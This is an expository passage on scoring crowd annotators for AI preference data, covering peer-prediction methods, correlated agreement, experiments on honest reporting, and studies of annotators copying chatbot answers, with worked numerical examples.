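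Alimohammadi and colleagues propose a way to weight raters without penalising consistent dissent. They first fit the model that Community Notes uses, which accounts for each rater's leniency and viewpoint. They then calculate the difference between each actual rating and the model's prediction, and weight each rater by the inverse of their average squared difference. Someone who regularly disagrees with the majority can keep a high weight if the model can predict their disagreements. On Community Notes data, this weighting reduced the average error in predicting the following week's ratings by 5.7 per cent and the median error by 28 per cent.

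A rater can be predictable without being careful. Suppose the underlying helpfulness of notes has a standard deviation of 0.2, and a conscientious rater's scores typically differ from the model's predictions by 0.3. Someone who marked every note helpful without reading it would differ by only about 0.2, and so would get more than twice the conscientious rater's weight. Alimohammadi and colleagues leave open how people would behave if they knew about the rule. A requester who adopted the rule would still need some gold questions to catch people who give the same answer every time.

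## Peer-prediction scores that reward honest work

Plain agreement scores discourage honest answers when the popular answer is more likely than the honest one to match a colleague's. Peer prediction is a family of scoring methods that also compare annotators with one another and need no known answers, but they reward an answer for how much it reveals about a colleague's answer, not simply for matching it. Under the right assumptions, these methods are incentive compatible, meaning that honest reporting is an annotator's best choice, but annotation work doesn't always meet those assumptions.

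### Scoring a forecast instead of a match

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced the first method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004; final version published in 2005). They had in mind product reviews and ratings of online sellers, where a buyer who has a bad experience may still expect the next buyer to have a good one.

In the peer-prediction method, a rater reports only what they observed. The system uses that report to forecast another rater's report, and pays the first rater according to the forecast's accuracy. In one example, half of the products are good and half are bad. Raters have a favourable experience with 85 per cent of the good products and 45 per cent of the bad ones. The chance that the next rater's report will be favourable is therefore 71 per cent after a favourable report and 54 per cent after an unfavourable one.

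A rater with an unfavourable experience would therefore lie if the system paid for matches, because a favourable report matches 54 per cent of the time and an honest one only 46 per cent. One of the payment rules that Miller and colleagues suggest is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what the other rater actually reported. This rater's expected payments are then:

- honest (unfavourable) report: 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69
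- false (favourable) report: 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75

Honesty now pays better, and the negative numbers don't matter because the system can add the same amount to every payment. It can also multiply the payments to make effort worthwhile, but this gets expensive. In this example, a rater who tries the product earns only 0.024 more than one who reports a favourable experience without trying it. To cover $1.25 of effort, the system would have to multiply every payment by about 52, and the payment for a single rating could then vary by $47.

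The method also requires the system to have accurate figures for how common each type of product is and how often raters like each type. The raters must believe the same figures, or at least trust the system's calculation.

A further problem is that honesty is the best choice only if the other rater is honest too. Suppose everyone reports a favourable experience whatever happened. Each rater then gets ln 0.71 = −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 when everyone is honest. Anyone who switches to an unfavourable report gets −0.62, so nobody gains by changing alone. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, and it is an uninformative one because the reports don't depend on what anyone observed. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, point out that honesty typically isn't the equilibrium with the highest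 payoff.

### Asking what others will answer

A requester rarely knows in advance how annotators' opinions are related. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes two ways to handle this. The requester can ask the annotators for the missing information or have each of them do several similar tasks.

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) describes a scoring method in which each person gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. The method gives high scores to answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted, and it also rewards accurate predictions.

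In the earlier medicine example, a rater prefers response B because response A gives the wrong dose, but expects 60 per cent of the others to pick A. Raters who missed the error may think that almost everyone will pick A. Suppose the average prediction is that 30 per cent will choose B, and 40 per cent actually do. The score for each answer is the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share:

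- B: ln(0.40/0.30) = 0.29
- A: ln(0.60/0.70) = −0.15

The rater can therefore expect to score higher with B despite being in the minority. The reasoning is that people treat their own opinion as some evidence of what others think. Someone who prefers B will usually expect more support for B than other people do, and so expect the group to underestimate it.

Prelec's method doesn't require the requester to know how opinions are distributed, but it adds a prediction question to every task. It also needs a very large group, because the proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes infinitely many people. Later versions work with small groups. In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) preferred to avoid prediction questions because the forms are cumbersome and people reason badly about probabilities.

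### Subtracting agreement that means nothing

In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh removed the need for both the prior knowledge and the predictions in tasks with two possible answers. Each annotator does several tasks, some of which a colleague also does. The annotator earns 1 point if the two give the same answer to a shared task, and loses 1 point if their answers to two different tasks match. This is the simplest form of correlated agreement, Shnayder and colleagues' name for their more general version.

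Suppose two raters answer yes-or-no questions whose correct answer is "yes" half the time, and each is independently right 70 per cent of the time. On a shared task, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent of the time. On unrelated tasks, each says "yes" half the time, so they agree 0.5² + 0.5² = 50 per cent of the time. Their average score is the difference, 0.58 − 0.50 = 0.08.

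| What the two raters do | Agreement on the same task | Agreement on different tasks | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answer honestly | 58% | 50% | 0.08 |
| Both always say "yes" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| One is honest, the other always says "yes" | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Both reverse their honest answers | 58% | 50% | 0.08 |

Saying "yes" to everything is still an equilibrium, because a rater whose colleague does this scores zero whatever they answer. But it no longer earns a higher score than honest work. Two raters who both reverse their answers score as well as honest ones, since the formula only compares their answers with each other. They would have to coordinate and would gain nothing by it, and a few gold questions would reveal the reversal.

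The subtraction also solves the problem of rare answers. In the earlier cat example, an annotator who sees a cat expects a colleague to report it with a probability of about 38 per cent. But colleagues report a cat in about 5 per cent of all photographs, so "cat" earns 0.38 − 0.05 = 0.33 on average, while "no cat" earns 0.62 − 0.95 = −0.33. The annotator does better by reporting the cat, even though the colleague will probably not report it.

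Peer-prediction scores reward honest work only if the two raters' answers are positively correlated, so that one rater seeing a cat makes it more likely that the other saw one too. The tasks must also look alike beforehand, and the raters must not know which tasks the requester will compare.

The score is noisy enough that, after 100 scored tasks, about 11 per cent of the honest raters in the table would have a negative total through bad luck. Shnayder and colleagues mention that a requester can average over all available pairs of unrelated tasks instead of drawing one pair at random. With enough pairs, this would lower the figure to about 4 per cent. A requester who removed everyone with a negative score after a week could still lose some careful raters.

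### More than two possible answers

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule can fail when some answers are close to one another. Suppose raters classify chatbot responses as safe, borderline or harmful. The chances of each pair of honest judgements on the same response are:

| | Second rater: safe | Second rater: borderline | Second rater: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First rater: safe** | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
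| **First rater: borderline** | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| **First rater: harmful** | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Honest raters agree on 66 per cent of shared responses and 37.5 per cent of unrelated ones, so they score 0.285. If both report "harmful" whenever they think a response is borderline, they agree on 84 per cent of shared responses and 50 per cent of unrelated ones. Their score rises to 0.34, and the requester can no longer tell borderline responses from harmful ones.

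Shnayder and colleagues remove this incentive by changing what counts as a match. For each pair of answers *i* and *j*, they calculate

Δᵢⱼ = P(first rater sees *i* and second sees *j*) − P(first sees *i*) × P(second sees *j*).

If Δᵢⱼ is positive, the two answers occur together more often than by chance, and the formula counts them as matching. In the example, Δ for "borderline" and "harmful" is 0.09 − 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0275, so they count as matching. Honest raters now score 0.34, the same as those who merge the two categories.

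No strategy beats honesty. The two raters' strategies determine which Δ values count towards the average score. Honest reporting counts every positive value and no negative one, so no other selection can have a larger sum. If a rater's answers don't depend on the task, the values that count add up to zero, because every row and column of Δ adds up to zero.

Shnayder and colleagues call this property informed truthfulness, meaning that no strategy scores higher than honesty and every strategy that ignores the task scores lower. It is weaker than strong truthfulness, under which only consistently relabelling the answers can score as high as honesty. The raters in the example score no lower if they merge "borderline" and "harmful", so a requester who needs that distinction would have to encourage it some other way.

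Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer assessments by students on online courses, covering 104 questions. The condition that makes the simpler rule strongly truthful held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more than three. Correlated agreement was strongly truthful, apart from some possible relabellings, for roughly half of all the questions.

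The requester needs to know only which pairs of answers tend to occur together, not the exact probabilities. With enough tasks, it can learn this from the annotators' reports. It splits the tasks into two halves and uses the pattern in each half to score the other, so that no annotator's answer to a task affects what counts as a match on it. In the proof, the number of tasks needed grows with the cube of the number of possible answers, so going from two possible answers to seven could require about 43 times as many tasks.

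### Trick or treat

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people would report honestly under peer prediction. It used a rule by Jurca and Faltings that includes Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's original method as a special case. Nearly 2,000 Mechanical Turk workers played 861 games, not counting a pilot.

In the game, the players were children collecting sweets on Halloween. Each round, a group visited one of two types of house, chosen with equal probability. One type gave out M&M's 20 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent, and both otherwise gave out gummy bears. Each child secretly received one sweet and told a clown which kind it was. The clown couldn't check, and paid each child between $0.10 and $1.50 based on what the whole group claimed. Players had to pass a quiz on the rules before starting, and at the end they received $1 plus a bonus equal to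 their average payment.

Players stayed in the same group for 20 or 30 rounds and saw a summary of the others' earlier claims. They couldn't talk to one another. The researchers tried four payment rules:

| Payment rule | Expected pay if all are honest | Pay if players coordinate | Games that reached a coordinated equilibrium | Games that reached honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, "M&M's" pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 if all say "M&M's" | 46% | about 5% |
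| Three players, both answers pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 if all say the same | 36% on "gummy bears" | under 4% |
| Four players, no equilibrium in which all say the same | $0.90 | $1.50 for three players, $0.90 for the fourth | under 5% | none |
| Four players, saying the same pays badly | $0.50 | $0.15 | under 2% | none |

The first two results are to be expected if people respond to money. The last two are more worrying for peer prediction, because the researchers had made coordination hard or unprofitable and players still didn't settle on honesty. Under the third rule, more than half of the players chose almost at random, perhaps because they couldn't work out what paid best.

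In a fifth version, each person played alone for a fixed $0.90 a round. Two-thirds were honest throughout, compared with about 15 to 20 per cent under three of the peer-prediction rules. The payment table may have led people to think they should look for a strategy. But the comparison isn't perfect, because solo players also had no group to coordinate with and no earlier claims to look at.

The experiment is weaker evidence about annotation than about games. Honesty took the players no effort, since they only had to report a sweet they had already seen, so the experiment couldn't show whether peer prediction makes people work harder. The instructions also made clear that false claims were acceptable, and annotators rarely get a table of payments or stay with the same two colleagues for 20 tasks, as the players did. The researchers suggest that the methods may suit work in which honesty takes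 much more effort than strategic answering. They also mention a more favourable result from John, Loewenstein and Prelec's 2012 survey of psychologists, in which more respondents admitted to questionable research practices when the survey used the Bayesian truth serum.

The Halloween players did not play under correlated agreement. That rule removes the extra profit from everyone giving the same answer, but the fourth payment rule did too.

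### Shortcuts that everyone can see

A bigger weakness of correlated agreement is that it can reward raters for agreeing on a feature that varies from task to task but is unrelated to quality. Suppose length is unrelated to quality, and two raters always choose the longer response without reading either one. If the longer response appears first half the time, they agree on 100 per cent of shared tasks and 50 per cent of unrelated ones. They score 0.50, more than six times the honest raters' 0.08.

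Response length is a low-effort signal here, since several annotators can base the same answer on it without much work. A chatbot's output is another, and a newer version of correlated agreement tries to account for shared answers of that kind. In their 2016 paper on limited access to ground truth, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that the problem is general. If a requester doesn't know how honest opinions are distributed and scores annotators only against one another, the formula can't distinguish careful judgement from any other pattern they share. When careful judgement is more work than using a low-effort signal, there are always situations in which everyone earns more by using the signal.

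Their alternative is the scheme described earlier, with trusted checks on some tasks and flat pay for the rest. Suppose one point of score is worth $25 and reading a task carefully takes $1.25 worth of time. On checked tasks, the requester compares the rater's answer with the trusted one and subtracts chance agreement as before. A careful rater averages 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 points per checked task, worth $5, while a rater who picks the longer response earns nothing on these tasks. Careful reading therefore pays for itself once the requester checks a quarter of the tasks, whatever the other raters do.

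If the requester uses correlated agreement for the unchecked tasks, raters who share the shortcut earn $12.50 on each of them and honest raters earn $2. With a share *p* of tasks checked, raters as a group do better by reading only if

5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) − 1.25 > 12.5(1 − *p*),

which means checking about 76 per cent of tasks. Gao and colleagues' result that flat pay needs no more checks than peer prediction holds for every method they knew of that didn't require the requester to know the distribution of opinions. The proof for the methods that ask for predictions needs an extra condition on how the requester scores them.

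In their reply, Shnayder and colleagues accept that unintended signals are a pervasive problem, and say these do no harm if honest reading earns a higher score than any alternative signal could. Raters who rely on a signal that is the same for nearly every task usually earn less than honest readers, because they also agree on unrelated tasks. But if a signal divides the tasks evenly and everyone reads it the same way, raters who use it earn 0.50, the highest possible average on a yes-or-no task. Even raters who are right 95 per cent of the time earn only 0.405.

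A requester might also accept that honesty isn't the most profitable outcome for the group, as long as honest raters have no reason to change. In this example, a rater whose colleagues all read carefully earns $2 − $1.25 = $0.75 by doing the same and nothing by picking the longer response. So honesty can last without any checks, but reading stops being worthwhile once more than about 5 per cent of colleagues use the shortcut. If careful raters were right 95 per cent of the time instead of 70, that threshold would rise to about 39 per cent. Correlated agreement is therefore safer on easier tasks, for which gold questions are also easier to write.

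Trusted checks have the same limits as gold questions on matters of taste. Gao and colleagues assume that the evaluator's judgements are unbiased. That is reasonable for a student essay with a marking scheme or a medical claim that an expert can look up, but not for two responses that differ only in tone. *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, by Shnayder and Parkes, uses three million student assessments to simulate how peer-prediction methods perform without trusted checks, including when participants coordinate on signals that carry little information.

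### Annotators who learn as they go

Most of this theory assumes that people understand the scoring rule and choose one strategy for every task. Real annotators are more likely to try different strategies and keep using those that seem to earn rewards. Feng, Yu and Chen (2022) studied whether such people would end up reporting honestly under correlated agreement in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*.

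The model has two annotators answering yes-or-no questions. Before each task, each annotator chooses whether to answer honestly, reverse the honest answer, say "yes" regardless of the question, or say "no" regardless. They base the choice on what each option would have earned so far, and increasingly favour the one that is ahead. An annotator earns one point for matching the other's answer to the same task and loses one point for matching the other's answer to the previous task.

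Under this rule, someone who always says "yes" can never total more than one point, because each "yes" from the colleague adds a point on one task and subtracts it on the next. When the colleague is honest, honest answers earn an average of 0.08 points per task, or about 8 points after 100 tasks. The more honest one annotator becomes, the more points the other gains by being honest. Feng and colleagues prove that the pair will eventually either both answer honestly or both reverse their answers.

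The proof doesn't cover every kind of learner. In economics, learners have no regret if, in the long run, they do about as well as the best single strategy would have done. Feng and colleagues show that this isn't enough, because two annotators with no regret could still collude on a sequence of answers that ignores the tasks. A revised version of the paper corrects the main theorem published in 2022 by adding a condition on how quickly annotators stop experimenting once one option is clearly ahead. The revision says that the original simulations used probabilities that broke one of the theorem's assumptions, so they illustrate how learners behave but don't verify the result.

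The theorem also requires each kind of agreement to be more common than either kind of disagreement. The cat photographs don't meet this condition, because both annotators report a cat in only 1.8 per cent of them, while the first reports a cat and the second doesn't in 3.1 per cent. The model also leaves out shortcuts whose answers vary between tasks, such as choosing the longer response. An annotator who found such a shortcut, and whose colleagues had found it too, would learn to keep using it for the same reason that the model's annotators learn to be honest.

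### Comparisons and rankings

Preference data creates another difficulty, because the same responses may appear in several comparisons. If one response beats a second and the second beats a third, the first will probably beat the third, so the tasks aren't independent. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) presents a method that uses this dependence. Suppose a rater says that response A is better than response B. This makes it more likely that a colleague will prefer a third response, C, to B, and less likely that another colleague will prefer C to A. The rater gains a point if the first colleague prefers C to B and loses one if the second prefers C to A. The paper's tests used existing data on sushi preferences and from the music site Last.fm.

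*Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, 2025) proposes a method for RLHF called Acyclic Peer Agreement. Its model lets annotators choose how much effort to make and whether to report honestly, and uses the same assumptions about preferences as reward models do. The paper defines three properties that a good method should have: uninformed equilibrium incompatibility (which concerns answers given without looking), ω-Bayes–Nash incentive compatibility (which concerns honesty) and effort competitiveness. In the abstract, Manyika and colleagues say only that they "hope to prove" that their method can satisfy all three, so a designer should treat these properties as goals rather than established guarantees.

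*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method in which each rater ranks several items and is scored by how many pairs a colleague puts in the same order. Two raters who rank four responses have six pairs to compare. This is a plain agreement score, but the paper proves that it rewards honesty if the items are interchangeable before anyone examines them and each rater is more likely to put a pair in the right order than the wrong one. Under those conditions, a rater who thinks B is better than A should always consider a colleague more likely to agree than disagree.

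Chen and colleagues also show that, if the other raters are honest, honesty gives a rater the best chance of reaching any given score. Most peer-prediction methods guarantee only that honesty maximises a rater's average score, which is enough if every point is worth the same amount of money. But if the platform removes everyone below a pass mark, a rater may prefer a safe score to one that is higher on average but riskier. Chen and colleagues' stronger guarantee still holds when points near the pass mark matter more than others.

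The medicine example violates their assumptions, however. The rater expects most colleagues to choose the fluent response because it is fluent, so the two responses weren't interchangeable to begin with. The proof that honesty is also best for the group assumes that raters can't coordinate using an outside ordering of the items, which rules out shortcuts like choosing the longer response. A requester could reduce the problem by comparing only responses of similar length and style, though raters might find another shortcut.

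Chen and colleagues tested their method on artificial data and a collection of sushi rankings, not on paid annotators. Some researchers have used peer prediction with real participants outside annotation. *Swissnoise* (Garcin and Faltings, 2014) describes an experimental polling platform on which peer prediction performed about as well as prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. *Paying for the Truth* describes an experiment in India in which farmers reported on their neighbours, knowing that the reports would help decide who won cash prizes. The farmers therefore had a stake in the result itself, unlike most annotators. Researchers have also applied peer prediction to AI models, where it predicted a model's honesty better than a much weaker AI judge did.

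## When annotators copy a model's answers

Correlated agreement can pay raters for agreeing on anything that varies from task to task, even the length of a response. A chatbot's answer is a more tempting shortcut than length, because a rater can get it in seconds and it is often right. Researchers use the term "cheap signal" for an answer like this, which takes little effort to get and which several annotators can share.

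### Why copying can raise a score

The most obvious benefit of copying a model is a higher agreement score. *TaP* (2025), a paper on generating preference data, compared people's and models' choices on 300 pairs of responses. People agreed with one another nearly 80 per cent of the time and with models roughly 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Models agreed with one another more than 90 per cent of the time. A rater who copies a model should therefore match honest colleagues at least as often as an honest rater does, and match other copiers even more often.

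*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) found something similar when six people and two language models sorted web documents by subject, type and difficulty. Each of the six agreed more with the models than with the other people. A model's answers are probably closer to the typical human answer than any one person's, because each person has quirks the others don't share.

Suppose honest raters match both one another and the chatbot 80 per cent of the time, copiers match one another 92 per cent of the time, and a quarter of raters copy. On average, a copier then agrees with other raters 83 per cent of the time, and an honest rater 80 per cent. The advantage is small, but the copier also skips the reading, and skipping it was worth $1.25 a task in the earlier example.

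The evidence is mixed on whether copying saves time. In a summarising experiment, workers who admitted using a language model finished in 22 per cent less time than the others. In a 2025 survey experiment, suspected users took a median of ten minutes, compared with six for the others, though this difference could be due to chance. Moving questions into a chatbot and answers back out takes time, so copying may save little when the questions are short. It would probably save more when the alternative is reading two long responses.

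Copied answers may also pass gold questions. Liu and colleagues choose as gold questions the comparisons on which a reward model is most certain. Other research suggests that models and people agree most on comparisons like these. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026), a model's choices matched people's more often as its estimated confidence rose. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), which compared persuasive arguments, the correlation between a model's choices and people's was 0.49 overall and 0.66 on pairs the model had rated as far apart.

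Copied answers seem most likely to pass on gold questions chosen because a reward model was certain of the answers, though none of these works tested this. If a chatbot is right on 95 per cent of such questions, someone who copies it has a 99 per cent chance of getting at least eight out of ten right, compared with 93 per cent for an annotator who is right 90 per cent of the time.

A requester could include questions that popular chatbots get wrong and that an expert has answered, such as a comparison in which the fluent response gives the wrong dose. If five of the ten gold questions were like this, a copier would get about five right and fail. But careful annotators would also find these questions harder. One who got 90 per cent of the ordinary questions and 70 per cent of the hard ones right would reach the pass mark of eight only 68 per cent of the time. Lowering the mark to seven would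 raise that to 89 per cent and still exclude the copier. The requester would need to replace the hard questions as chatbots improved.

### How often it happens

The best-known estimates of copying date from 2023 and cover writing tasks. For *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) asked 161 people on Prolific to summarise scientific abstracts. They trained a classifier on summaries written before chatbots were common and on summaries by GPT-4 and ChatGPT, and it classified about a third of the new summaries as the work of a language model. The same team had earlier estimated the share on Mechanical Turk at 33 to 46 per cent.

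In a second experiment with 720 people, estimated language model use fell from 28 to 16 per cent when the researchers directly asked workers not to use a model and showed the abstract as an image to make copying harder. A vaguer request to use "your own words" had little effect. Summaries that the classifier attributed to a model were more alike than the others, but they also kept more of the abstracts' important keywords, so a requester who scored by keywords would have rated them higher.

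People are most likely to use a chatbot for work like summarising, so we can infer little from these figures about choosing between two responses. Later studies covered other tasks. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) compared keystrokes with submitted answers for 928 participants on Prolific between May and July 2025. About 9 per cent submitted text that they apparently hadn't typed, despite measures to deter this. These participants outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations.

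*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports on a survey about drones and privacy run in July and August 2025. Xu and Malkin flagged participants who admitted using AI, who copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who pasted repeatedly into written answers. They flagged 8 per cent of 50 participants on Prolific and 84 per cent of 49 on Mechanical Turk. About 41 per cent of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together or using several accounts.

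In this study, 67 per cent of the suspected users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91 per cent of the others. The chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried all answered it correctly, so suspected users may have copied only the written answers from a chatbot and clicked through the rest. But 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, so the gap may mostly reflect a difference between the two platforms. The comparison of completion times has the same problem.

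The largest study, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), observed chatbot use directly. It used the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, covering 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. The researchers looked for conversations during a task, then had a language model judge whether ChatGPT had supplied any of the requested answer.

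Workers had used ChatGPT in 1 per cent of submissions, and the rate did not clearly change over more than three years. Some 68 per cent of the workers had used ChatGPT at least once, but only 13.5 per cent had used it on 2 per cent or more of their submissions. The 21 heaviest users, about 5 per cent of the group, made 64 per cent of all assisted submissions, or more than 200 each.

The true rate on Prolific could be higher or lower. Sehgal and colleagues selected regular ChatGPT users, which probably raises the estimate. They couldn't see conversations with other chatbots, although three-quarters of the participants used another chatbot more than once a month. They also couldn't check what people finally submitted, and people willing to donate their chat histories may have had less to hide than most.

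None of these studies measured copying by people paid to produce preference data, but Sehgal and colleagues come closest. More than half of the assisted submissions included a choice, rating or other answer from a fixed range, and 55 per cent included help with a personal or evaluative response, so people do ask chatbots which option to pick. Assistance was also more common on longer and better-paid submissions, so it might be more common in preference work than in ordinary surveys. But AI companies may check their contractors more closely than researchers check survey participants.

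Researchers approved 99.6 per cent of the assisted submissions for payment. They paid for all 60 submissions where they had made a payment decision and the instructions in the ChatGPT conversation clearly prohibited AI. By contrast, contractors on the OpenAI projects said using AI was the quickest way to lose the work.

### Suggestions on the screen

Annotators' answers can move towards a model's even when nobody secretly copies. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 people on Prolific to label passages from community conversations. In the main experiment, annotators read 200 passages about health and vaccination in New York and chose from 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each passage, and the researchers accepted a label if at least three of the five chose it.

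Some annotators worked without help. Others saw GPT-4's suggestions as a list of tags below the passage, as a list identified as coming from AI, or as highlighted options in the form. Majority votes included 40 per cent of GPT-4's labels when annotators worked without help and 81 to 87 per cent when they saw suggestions. The share chosen by all five annotators was 8 per cent without help and 38 per cent when the form highlighted the labels.

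The annotators who saw suggestions took longer, averaging 66 to 79 seconds a passage compared with 54 for those without help, though an extra question about the suggestions may account for some of the difference. They were also more confident in their answers. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) reports the opposite effect on speed when two annotators labelled short texts for emotion. They took about 50 per cent longer without a model's labels and agreed only slightly less, so the team went back to showing the labels. Two people are too few to outweigh the larger experiment, but suggestions may save more time on simple tasks.

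Schroeder and colleagues then used the labels to grade GPT-4. They calculated its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the model finds. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the majority labels of unaided annotators and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. The score of Llama, another language model, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the researchers graded it against labels from people who had seen Llama's suggestions.

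The suggestions also changed what someone would conclude about the community. Unaided annotators found four passages in which people based vaccine decisions on data, while those who saw GPT-4's list found 19.

This looks more like anchoring than copying. The researchers showed people the suggestions, so using them broke no rule, and these people spent as long on each passage as those working alone. People choosing among 20 labels without help probably miss some that apply, so some may have accepted a label because the suggestion drew their attention to something they had missed. The experiment can't separate those cases from deference.

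The researchers' test questions also failed to detect anchoring. Annotators got about 12 per cent of them wrong, with no clear difference between those who saw suggestions and those who didn't. The questions came from cases on which nearly everyone in an earlier group had agreed, so an annotator could pass them and still follow the model on doubtful cases. Agreement between annotators also rises if they all see the same suggestions. A requester who wants independent judgements should hide the model's answer until the annotator has entered one, since changing the scoring rule would leave the suggestion visible.

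### Taking the chatbot's answer into account

Hiding suggestions doesn't help when annotators can open a chatbot themselves. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts correlated agreement to this case by crediting raters only for agreement that a chatbot's answer doesn't explain.

The ordinary version of the formula detects annotators who always pick the first response. But a chatbot's choice varies from task to task, so annotators who copy it agree far more often on shared tasks than on unrelated ones, and the formula treats that pattern as a sign of careful work.

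The conditioned version works as follows for a comparison of two responses:

1. The requester asks a chatbot to do the tasks, or a sample of them.
2. The requester sorts the tasks into two groups, according to which response the chatbot picked.
3. Within a group, the formula compares a rater's answer with a colleague's answer to the same task. A match earns one point. This is the bonus.
4. The formula compares the rater's same answer with the colleague's answer to a different task in that group. A match costs one point. This is the penalty.
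5. The formula averages these scores over many pairs of tasks and weights each group by its share of the tasks.

If *k* is the chatbot's answer, the expected score is the sum, over every possible *k*, of

P(chatbot answers *k*) × [P(match on the same task, given *k*) − P(match on different tasks, given *k*)].

Suppose the first and second responses are equally likely to be better, the chatbot and each honest rater are right 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Among the tasks on which the chatbot picked the first response, an honest rater picks it 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of the time. Within this group, two honest raters give the same answer 58 per cent of the time on the same task and 0.58² + 0.42² = 51.3 per cent of the time on different tasks. Their score is the difference, about 0.067. The result is the same for the tasks on which the chatbot picked the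 second response.

Two copiers pick the first response on every task in this group. Their answers always match, whether the formula compares the same task or different tasks, so they score zero. A copier paired with an honest colleague also scores zero, because the honest colleague picks the first response 58 per cent of the time whichever task the formula uses.

| Pair of raters | Ordinary correlated agreement | Conditioned on the chatbot's answer |
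|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.08 | 0.067 |
| One honest, one copying | 0.08 | 0 |
| Both copying | 0.50 | 0 |

A rater who copies the chatbot while a colleague rates honestly scores as high as an honest rater under the ordinary formula, but copying scores zero under the conditioned formula whatever the colleague does. The conditioned formula also doesn't lower a rater's score simply for agreeing with the chatbot, which honest raters do 58 per cent of the time in this example. Honest raters earn their score because they tend to agree with one another about when the chatbot is wrong.

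When there are more than two possible answers, the requester estimates which answers count as matching using the same method as in the ordinary version, but separately for each group. Widespread copying could distort these estimates because they come from the raters' own answers.

### When copiers use something else

The copiers in the example score zero because they use the same answers as the requester. Suppose instead that they all use a second chatbot, which is also right 70 per cent of the time and gives the same answer as the requester's chatbot on 80 per cent of tasks. Within a group, two of these copiers agree on every shared task, but their answers to different tasks match only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of the time. They therefore score 0.32, nearly five times as much as two honest raters.

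An annotator who copies the second chatbot's answers scores only about 0.03 when paired with an honest colleague, so copying lowers an annotator's score when few colleagues do it. But once about 11 per cent of colleagues use the second chatbot, copying it gives a higher score than answering honestly, even ignoring the effort it saves.

Zhang and colleagues found this weakness in real data. When the copier used a different model from the requester, the copier's answers often remained clearly related to people's answers after the correction. Some relationship remained even when both used the same model, because its answers vary between runs. The researchers suggest that a requester who doesn't know which model annotators use could calculate a score for each likely model and keep the lowest. This wouldn't cover a model the requester hadn't thought of.

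Copying is harder to deal with when annotators read a task and then blend their own view with the chatbot's. Zhang and colleagues prove that honest work scores higher than doing some tasks honestly and giving random or copied answers for the rest. The proof assumes that, after the correction, honest answers are more closely related to one another than copied answers are to honest ones or to each other. It doesn't cover blending. For that, they need much stronger assumptions, under which the requester's chatbot accounts for almost everything the copied answers have in common, and their data didn't support those assumptions.

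They regard blending as complex and impractical, and their example is indeed odd, with an annotator answering "yes" if either their own reading or the chatbot's answer is "yes". But reading a comparison and asking a chatbot only when unsure is also blending, and it is an ordinary way to work. GlobalLogic apparently told its raters to do something like it. Sehgal and colleagues found that 40 per cent of assisted submissions contained only one exchange with ChatGPT, which suggests that many people ask about particular questions instead of handing over the whole task.

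Honest raters can also score low under the conditioned version when the chatbot is accurate. If they and the chatbot are all right 95 per cent of the time, they score only 0.077, compared with 0.405 under ordinary correlated agreement. They rarely disagree with the chatbot, so there is little to credit. Zhang and colleagues designed the method for work in which human judgement is the standard, and warn that it could reward the wrong patterns if models become much better than people at the task.

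### How well it finds copiers

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers. Two ordinary annotators and two experts, all recruited on Prolific, had rated each comparison on a five-point scale. Nobody knew which annotators, if any, had cheated, so the researchers treated them all as honest and replaced some with simulated cheaters.

Up to 20 per cent of the annotators became copiers who submitted GPT-4's answer to every task. Up to 20 per cent more answered at random, and up to another 20 per cent gave the most common answer nine times out of ten. The researchers measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen genuine annotator scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

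| Scoring method | Average AUC | AUC that 90 per cent of trials exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Dawid and Skene's method | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Ordinary correlated agreement | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Agreement that differs from the model's answer | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Conditioned correlated agreement | 0.85 | 0.77 |

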